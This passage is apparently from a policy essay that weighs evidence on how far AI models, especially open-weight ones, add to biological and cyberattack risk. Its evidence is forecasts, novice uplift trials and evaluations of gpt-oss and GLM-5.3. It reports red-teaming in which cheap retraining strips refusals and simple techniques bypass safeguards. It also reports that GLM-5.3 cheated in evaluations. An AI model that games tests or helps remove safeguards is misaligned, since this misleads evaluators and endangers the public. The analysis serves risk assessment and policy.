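The experts in the 2025 survey estimated a yearly risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with better AI, but better AI arrived sooner than they expected. They did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting until after 2030, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that later tests found it had already done so.

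Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and specialists how novices would do at three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete all three, but only 5% did. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

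The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. But the middle half of the original answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. New evidence may explain the narrowing, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that published forecasts can also anchor later forecasters, who then agree without knowing any more.

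A similar doubt applies to the review of Righetti's model. Six specialists and five superforecasters thought that the AI abilities he described would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, while he estimated a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Their estimates were close to his, but they had read his analysis before answering. Their 90% range for yearly deaths with AI help still ran from 550 to 250,000.

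Surveys about AI catastrophes in general disagree more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the estimates were at least 10% within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. Definitions may explain much of the gap, since that survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a much lower bar than a million deaths.

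Wording matters a lot in such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on one in which two descriptions of advanced AI produced median dates more than 69 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes forecasts by AI models. These are quick to update, but nobody can check them against past AI catastrophes either.

### Deciding without a reliable number

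Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Most insurance would fail this demanding test. A fire brigade, for example, would be a waste of money in a town that never had fires. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. This forecast has no reference class either, so it is discredited too if poor evidence discredits estimates of the danger from AI.

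Uncertainty alone does not favour permission over restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor favour permission because they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit freedom. This is a reasonable principle, and governments usually follow it for books. But a dangerous release would put people at risk without their consent, and they could demand a justification too. Better forecasts would not settle which group deserves the benefit of the doubt, because that is a moral question.

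Very low estimates deserve particular suspicion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued, using the safety of particle colliders as an example, that a calculation of a tiny risk may itself contain a mistake. Suppose an analyst calculates that the chance of a disaster is 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and in that case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then:

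(0.999 × 1 in a billion) + (0.001 × 1 in 10,000) = about 1 in 10 million

This is 100 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the same point about extinction from biological weapons. When an estimate is extremely low, more uncertainty usually means more risk, because there is less reason to be confident that the risk is low.

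The correction matters much less for an estimate of 0.1%. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the estimate is wrong, the overall risk falls to 0.09% if the true risk in that case is zero, and rises to 0.19% if it is 1%. The possibility of a mistake also doesn't justify a fear by itself, since someone still has to say why the risk would be substantial if the calculation failed. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that the corrected number must be a guess, because no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong. But leaving out the correction amounts to guessing that this chance is zero.

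In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than a probability. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six faces, so the evidence for a star supports a confidence of just 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two measures your ignorance.

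The next table uses Lohn's figures for two experts who both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%. He calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it.

| Expert | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

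A government might reasonably respond to the well-informed expert with safeguards and to the mostly ignorant one with research. To tell them apart, Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is both that a catastrophe will happen and that it will not.

Virology textbooks have been available for a long time without causing a catastrophe, which is evidence that they are unlikely to cause one. A powerful new model has no such record, so the Plausibility that it would cause a catastrophe may be much higher, even if there is little positive evidence for it.

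Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce alarming Plausibility figures and so motivate more aggressive policy. But a new laboratory technique also has no track record, so its Plausibility figures could be alarming too. A government that acted on Plausibility alone would have to restrict most new inventions, so its reasoning would again prove too much.

Lohn's method also depends on expert judgement, and its results vary with how an analyst combines the experts' answers. In one of his examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. The combined Plausibility of a catastrophe is about 4% under one standard rule and 32% under another.

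A government can also start from the decision and work out how accurate the probability needs to be. Suppose the break-even chance for a class of models is 0.01% a year. If every credible estimate lies between 0.1% and 1%, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the estimates run from 0.001% to 1%, the government should look for better evidence or a cheaper safeguard.

Experiments may supply some of the missing evidence sooner than the early, smaller harm that Astral Codex Ten advises waiting for. Righetti thinks the number of people who would attempt an attack will remain especially hard to estimate, although security agencies may have private information. He is more hopeful about estimating how often people could make a virus in a laboratory, because researchers can run trials comparing novices with and without AI. Turning the results into a risk estimate still takes judgement.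 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, leaves open whether even superforecasters can usefully estimate the chance that an AI ability gives attackers meaningful help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

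## What trials show AI adds to books and web search

Researchers can test part of the textbook comparison directly. They recruit people with little training, give half of them AI models and the internet and the other half only the internet, and set everyone the same task. If people are assigned at random, the two groups should be about equally able, so a large difference in results is probably due to AI. The internet-only group already has search engines, scientific papers, videos and online textbooks, so the difference is the uplift over ordinary sources of knowledge. It should be close to zero if, as Zuckerberg suggested in 2023, a model only repeats what anyone can find online.

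A trial like this measures what AI as a whole adds, which is usually more than a single new release adds. The equivalent trial for books would take away all books rather than one virology textbook, and few people would expect the group without books to do well. So a critic can accept that AI helps novices and still say that books help them more. The result matters because the cost-benefit version of the argument depends on an estimate of how much AI adds to the risk, which nobody had for several years.

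### Studies from 2023 and 2024

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 17 people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They pretended to be bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers chose because most people now have some immunity to it. The participants put openly malicious questions to Meta's original Llama 2, which almost always refused, and to a version that other developers had retrained to stop refusing, which almost always tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had enough information to obtain the virus, although one person came very close.

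The retraining cost about $200. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give people the means to acquire pandemic viruses, no matter how good the models' safeguards are.

Every participant had both models and could also search the web, so no group had the internet alone. The experiment therefore shows how much more people can get from a released model once someone removes its safeguards, but not how far the same people would have got with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues conceded that websites and scientific papers already contain enough information to map out several feasible routes to the virus. In the passage that 1a3orn rewrote to be about Google, they argued that a model makes this information easier to use. They also checked that the retrained model could supply the facts participants had missed, but they already knew which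 questions to ask it.

In 2024 Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, ran studies with the missing internet-only groups. Neither team found a statistically significant advantage for people who had a model, meaning that chance could easily have produced the differences. A small study can miss a real advantage, so this doesn't show that there was none. Both studies covered finding information and planning on paper, so they didn't test whether a model helps someone with the practical work. Models have improved so much since then that these results are poor evidence about the ones people can download now.

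### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of practical work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers, most of them from the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5.

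The trial ran with the companies' safety filters switched off, which makes the result more relevant to open models. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to practise measuring small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

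The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The last column below gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 76% |
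| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 5.9% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 2.5% |

AI did not help people finish the whole sequence, but it may have helped them grow cells, which the AI group did about six days sooner. The figure for regular attenders deserves some caution because it excludes people who dropped out, and because testing several tasks raises the chance of a lucky result.

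So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are consistent with the AI group's true success rate being anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high.

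The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than a planned one. It still suggests that a tenfold effect is very unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

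The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI were more likely to start a task, too. A real attacker would have no deadline, and someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

Chat records help explain why this progress did not lead to more successes. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes with DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice may not notice such mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for a skill people learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some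 confidence in AI, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways: participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything suspicious, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. It was harder in others, since they could not ask another person for help or study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, partly because newer tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences and people are getting better at using AI.

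The laboratory evidence on mid-2025 models favours critics who say that AI adds little for complete beginners. Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. But five people completed the sequence using only the internet, so some novices can do the work, and a tool that raised novices' success rate even modestly would add some risk.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a study that involved no laboratory work. Researchers from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did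 a single task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

The study used many of the same models as the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 4.16, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, at just over 17% compared with about 5% without it.

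The table gives average scores on four of the tests. The experts could use the internet but not AI.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | No score given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No score given |

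Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the result less striking. AI models working alone often did better than novices with AI, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

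The most interesting result for the textbook comparison comes from Long-Form Virology, a test in which Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key scientific paper. The group with AI did no better than the group without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper changed the task from finding the right source to understanding it. If so, a good part of AI's advantage on the other tests may come from finding the right document and picking out what matters. Librarians and search engines also help with this, but apparently not well enough to close the gap on those tests. A single test is weak evidence, especially since Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants.

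The Virology Capabilities Test, which appears in many safety reports, has 279 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. For each question, the person or model must select every correct statement from a list. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the best model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialisms. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that it therefore measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. That report covers only the 107 questions that do not need images, so its scores are not comparable with results on the full test. The omitted questions need images, and judging cells by their appearance was one of the practical skills in the laboratory trial.

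The two studies used such similar models that weaker AI cannot explain the smaller effect in the laboratory. Differences between the participants may explain some of the gap, since a few of Zhang's already had experience testing AI models. But most of it probably comes from the difference between answering questions and doing experiments, which also require someone to choose materials, keep cells alive for weeks and notice when something has gone wrong.

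Hong's participants had no instructions and had to do their own planning, so their results already include any help AI gave them with it. Multiplying the two studies' effects together would count that help twice. The laboratory trial is the better guide to the whole job of making a virus, although it leaves out obtaining the materials.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices found that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 gave notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for covering one model at a time and for using samples as small as 8 to 10 people. In a group of ten, one person's success changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

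### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so a trial of the released version may underestimate what the model can do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attacker they had in mind as a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

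The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser, and separately trained another version on hacking exercises. They kept the modified models private.

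Even after this treatment, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and beat it by one point on the fourth. gpt-oss was also much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the results and agreed that the modified model did not reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity.

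The modified gpt-oss usually did better at biology than the other open models tested, but not by much. In separate tests with SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI's researchers had not retrained DeepSeek R1 or the other open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. They concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of new biological capability, and this contributed to the decision to release the model.

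This is a good way to find out whether a release makes the best available open model more dangerous. But no novices took part, so any conclusion about whether the modified model would help one rests on test scores. The gap between the two 2026 studies shows how unreliable that inference can be. Any error here would probably overstate the danger, since the 2026 test scores overstated how much AI helped in the laboratory.

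Participants in both 2026 studies could use o3, and the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. The studies' results are therefore a reasonable guide to what an open model from August 2025 could add for a novice, but a poor guide to stronger open models such as Kimi K3, released a year later.

The gpt-oss study also suggests that removing only some hazardous material and biology data from training achieves little as a safeguard. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of certain biology data in gpt-oss's training. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had not had its biology data reduced in this way. The study did not test the more thorough removal that Greenblatt favoured.

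### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, some models can now do much of an attack by themselves, so the question is less often whether AI helps a novice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The table shows results that Z.ai published in August 2026, as Baptista and Chen reported. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

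| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming security flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly behind at exploiting them. Z.ai treated the model as risky enough to delay releasing the weights while selected security partners examined it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the delay lasted two weeks, after which anyone could download the model.

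The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment on 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for cyber work. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview had first done that spring. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

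Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the government's assessment also supports it. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) also emphasised how easily testers got past the safeguards. That matters less than it seems, because a capable team can train refusals out of an open model anyway. Skilled attackers would have been about as dangerous with GLM-5.3 even if its safeguards had resisted every simple trick. Better safeguards would mainly have stopped people who can't retrain a model themselves and don't look for a version that someone else has retrained.

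The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Cheating can raise a model's score above its actual hacking skill, so testers have to check how it reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right.

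These tests compare GLM-5.3 with other models, and none includes a group of hackers with only ordinary tools, so they cannot show how much the model adds to existing hacking software and web search. They show more about what it adds to earlier AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber abilities, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. For an attacker who would otherwise use GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 adds only its improvement over that version.

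Reports of actual harm are another kind of evidence. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a claim he made a few weeks earlier. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have led to more attacks, but that it would have accelerated existing trouble rather than caused the disaster some people had predicted.

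A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his argument, but he now says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word for what is coming. He expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

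The October disclosures are hard to interpret because defenders also use AI to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. A surge in disclosures could mean that software is becoming safer, that attackers will soon have more flaws to exploit, or both, depending on how quickly people install the patches. Counts of successful attacks would be better evidence, particularly if investigators could tell which models the attackers had used.

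### From uplift to expected deaths

A trial measures how often people succeed at a task, but the cost-benefit argument depends on the added chance of a catastrophe. To estimate the second from the first, the following table applies the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42, and both ends of its range, to two invented figures for the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic without AI. As before, the pandemic kills 30 million people.

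| Yearly chance without AI | Expected deaths without AI | Change if success is 0.74 times as likely | Change if 1.42 times | Change if 2.62 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | −780 | +1,260 | +4,860 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | −7,800 | +12,600 | +48,600 |

The trial provides only the multiplier, since no trial of novices can measure the risk without AI. That risk is ten times as high in one row as in the other, so with the same central estimate, AI adds 12,600 expected deaths a year instead of 1,260.

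The calculation also assumes that the attackers are beginners with access to a good laboratory. Righetti's model is mainly about people who already have relevant training, and AI may help them more. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, and they cite studies in which trained researchers worked faster with AI. A trial of biology graduates would therefore be more informative about Righetti's estimate than another trial of beginners.

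AI could also change the number of attempts. Gopal and colleagues argued that people are more likely to try something that looks feasible, and Hong's AI group was more willing to start tasks, which fits this idea. But those participants were paid volunteers doing lawful work, so the result is only weak evidence about criminals. If the number of attempts doubled and the success rate rose 1.42 times, the risk would be 2.84 times as high, and a trial that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

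A more precise multiplier would be useful but expensive to obtain. If about 6.6% of the internet group succeed, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The laboratory work for Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out six months later, in February 2026. By AISI's measurements, open models can catch up with the best closed ones in cybersecurity in about that time. If biology is similar, then by the time a trial's results appear, the public may be able to download models as capable as the ones it tested.

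## Whether scale, generality and irreversibility set AI apart

Suppose a large trial showed that biology graduates are twice as likely to succeed in making a virus with an AI model as with web search. A critic could reply that web search probably helps a lot compared with a library, and that governments allowed it anyway. Supporters of restrictions then have to explain why the step from search engines to AI is different. They usually point to scale, generality and irreversibility.

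The table compares an open model with three older sources of help. The search engine is one without built-in AI.

| | Virology textbook | Search engine | Human tutor | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers follow-up questions | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Does part of the work | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, on a computer |
| People it can help at once | Many | Billions | A few | Anyone with the hardware |
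| Range of subjects | One | Almost any | A few | Almost any |
| Someone can turn away a dangerous user | Not after sale | Yes | Yes | Not after release |
| The supplier can withdraw it | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In every row, at least one other column resembles the open model's, so the critic can name something society already tolerates for each feature.

### Scale

A human tutor can also answer follow-up questions and help with a failed experiment, often better than a model can, because a tutor in the laboratory can see that the cells are dying. Universities also produce biology graduates every year who are far more capable in the laboratory than a novice with a chatbot. Hardly anyone wants universities to stop teaching biology, so this kind of help cannot be what makes a model unacceptable.

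But a tutor can become suspicious of a pupil who only wants to know how to make influenza spread more easily, and may refuse to help or call the police. Nobody has to screen requests to a downloaded model, and its own refusals may be weak to begin with. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

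A tutor also has limited time, whereas anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an open model. One exercise in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt at this kind of exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

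At those prices, $1,000 buys 11 attempts with Opus 4.5, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 840 attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success. But more attempts don't help if the model can't do the task. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the network, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

A newer open model, GLM-5.3, has got further with real software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, concluded that attacks can now run "in a for loop", a programmer's term for repeating the same instructions.

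Running a thousand copies of a model helps much less with making a virus, because each attempt occupies a laboratory for weeks and a person still has to keep the cells alive.

Critics are right that these are differences of degree. Search engines also serve billions of people, and criminals automated their attacks long before they had AI. But differences of degree often determine what people may own. Many countries let adults buy fireworks but not artillery shells, though both are explosives. In the cost-benefit version of the argument, only degree matters, because a release becomes unacceptable once its added chance of catastrophe passes the break-even point.

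Scale does not distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. The big American companies probably run far more copies of their closed models than anyone runs of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, but they can turn their copies off.

### Generality

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most cybercrime is not limited by any one task. Criminals have to break into a network, stay there, spread to other machines and collect the money. Saxe argues that private AI agents could transform this business because they can help with several tasks at once.

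When a tool helps with several stages of a crime, its effects multiply. If a crime has five stages and the tool makes success at each stage 1.5 times as likely, the whole crime becomes about 7.6 times as likely to succeed, compared with 1.5 times if the tool helps with only one stage. The critic can answer that a library is general too, and that five good books might cover all five stages. But the reader would have to find the books and learn five subjects, so each book would probably help less than a model does. Trials would be needed to measure how much less.

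Generality makes a bigger difference to what anyone can check in advance. Nobody can read a model's weights the way an editor can read a virology textbook before printing it, so testers set the model tasks and may miss an ability they did not think to try. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe criminals who exploited people's trust in a familiar voice by using AI-generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. A team checking whether a model could find software flaws or provide virus recipes would have had little reason to test for this kind of fraud, and it could overlook a far more harmful use in the same way.

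The benefits of a general model are just as hard to list in advance. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Mozilla's report on open AI describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal.

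Under cost-benefit reasoning, generality therefore counts both for and against release. Suppose a release would save 400 lives and cause 1,000 expected deaths, and that a version twice as general would double both figures. The net loss would grow from 600 to 1,200. The same doubling would enlarge a net gain but would not turn it into a loss.

The result can change if the harms and benefits come from models of different strength. The cassava model is small enough to fit on a phone, so a rule that withheld only the most capable weights would not affect it. A model of that size probably could not guide anyone through making a virus. Restricting only the strongest models might therefore avoid most of the harm while keeping most of the benefits, although safety researchers and security teams sometimes need the strongest models.

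The signatories of the July letter worried that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues raised the same worry in 2024, citing the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which were so serious because many computers used Intel or ARM-based chips. People adapt open models in many ways, so the resulting products are less likely to fail together, but this helps only if the models are good enough to compete.

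### Irreversibility

A closed model can be withdrawn quickly, as happened in June 2026. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

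An order to Z.ai could not do the same to copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. But Anthropic's customers had no part in the decision, and they lost a tool they relied on. AISI lists protection from such losses as one of the benefits of open weights, since the provider cannot change or retire a model after people have built on it.

Printed books and posted genomes cannot be recalled either, so irreversibility alone does not distinguish model weights from things society publishes freely. But unlike a printed book's text, a model's abilities can grow after release. Someone may find an ability that testers missed, or add one by training the model further or connecting it to new tools.

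Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that within a few months AI became far more useful for finding security flaws. Mozilla credits better models and its own improved methods for steering them, running them at scale and combining them. People can apply new methods like these to weights they downloaded long before. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

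A critic can fairly answer that delayed danger is not unique to AI, because a published genome also grows more dangerous as DNA synthesis gets cheaper. But anyone who wants to use the genome has to get DNA from a company or a machine, and governments can control both, whereas someone can improve a model in private with only data and computing time. Using the improved model to make a biological weapon would still require DNA, though, so controls on DNA would help in both cases.

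Being unable to withdraw a model matters most when its release turns out to be a mistake. Suppose a model adds 1,200 expected deaths a year through an ability discovered a month after release. If the developer can withdraw the model then, the release causes 100 expected deaths. If it cannot, and society takes three years from release to build a defence, the release causes 3,600. But if someone else would have published an equally capable model five months later, the earlier release adds only five months of risk, or 500 expected deaths.

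Shevlane and Dafoe reject that last discount. They think researchers should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every developer could excuse its release by pointing to the others. That question is right for a government that sets a rule for everyone. It suits a single company less well, because the company cannot stop a foreign competitor, and the effect of its release depends on how soon other open models would catch up.

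### How much warning the lag gives

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score and counting back to the day a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of test scores. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses a similar index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla used the length of the tasks that models can complete.

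AISI looked only at cybersecurity, as did Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The analysis *how far behind are open models* combined 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
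| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some developers of open models train on public test questions, or on very similar ones, which makes their models look better than they are. The gap on real work may therefore be larger than public tests show. But researchers often run private tests through outside hosting services, and a badly configured service can make an open model look worse than it is.

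The sources disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed since 2025, while the 17-benchmark analysis found that the general gap had grown since January 2025. Raschka's figures for individual releases show no clear direction. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December 2026.

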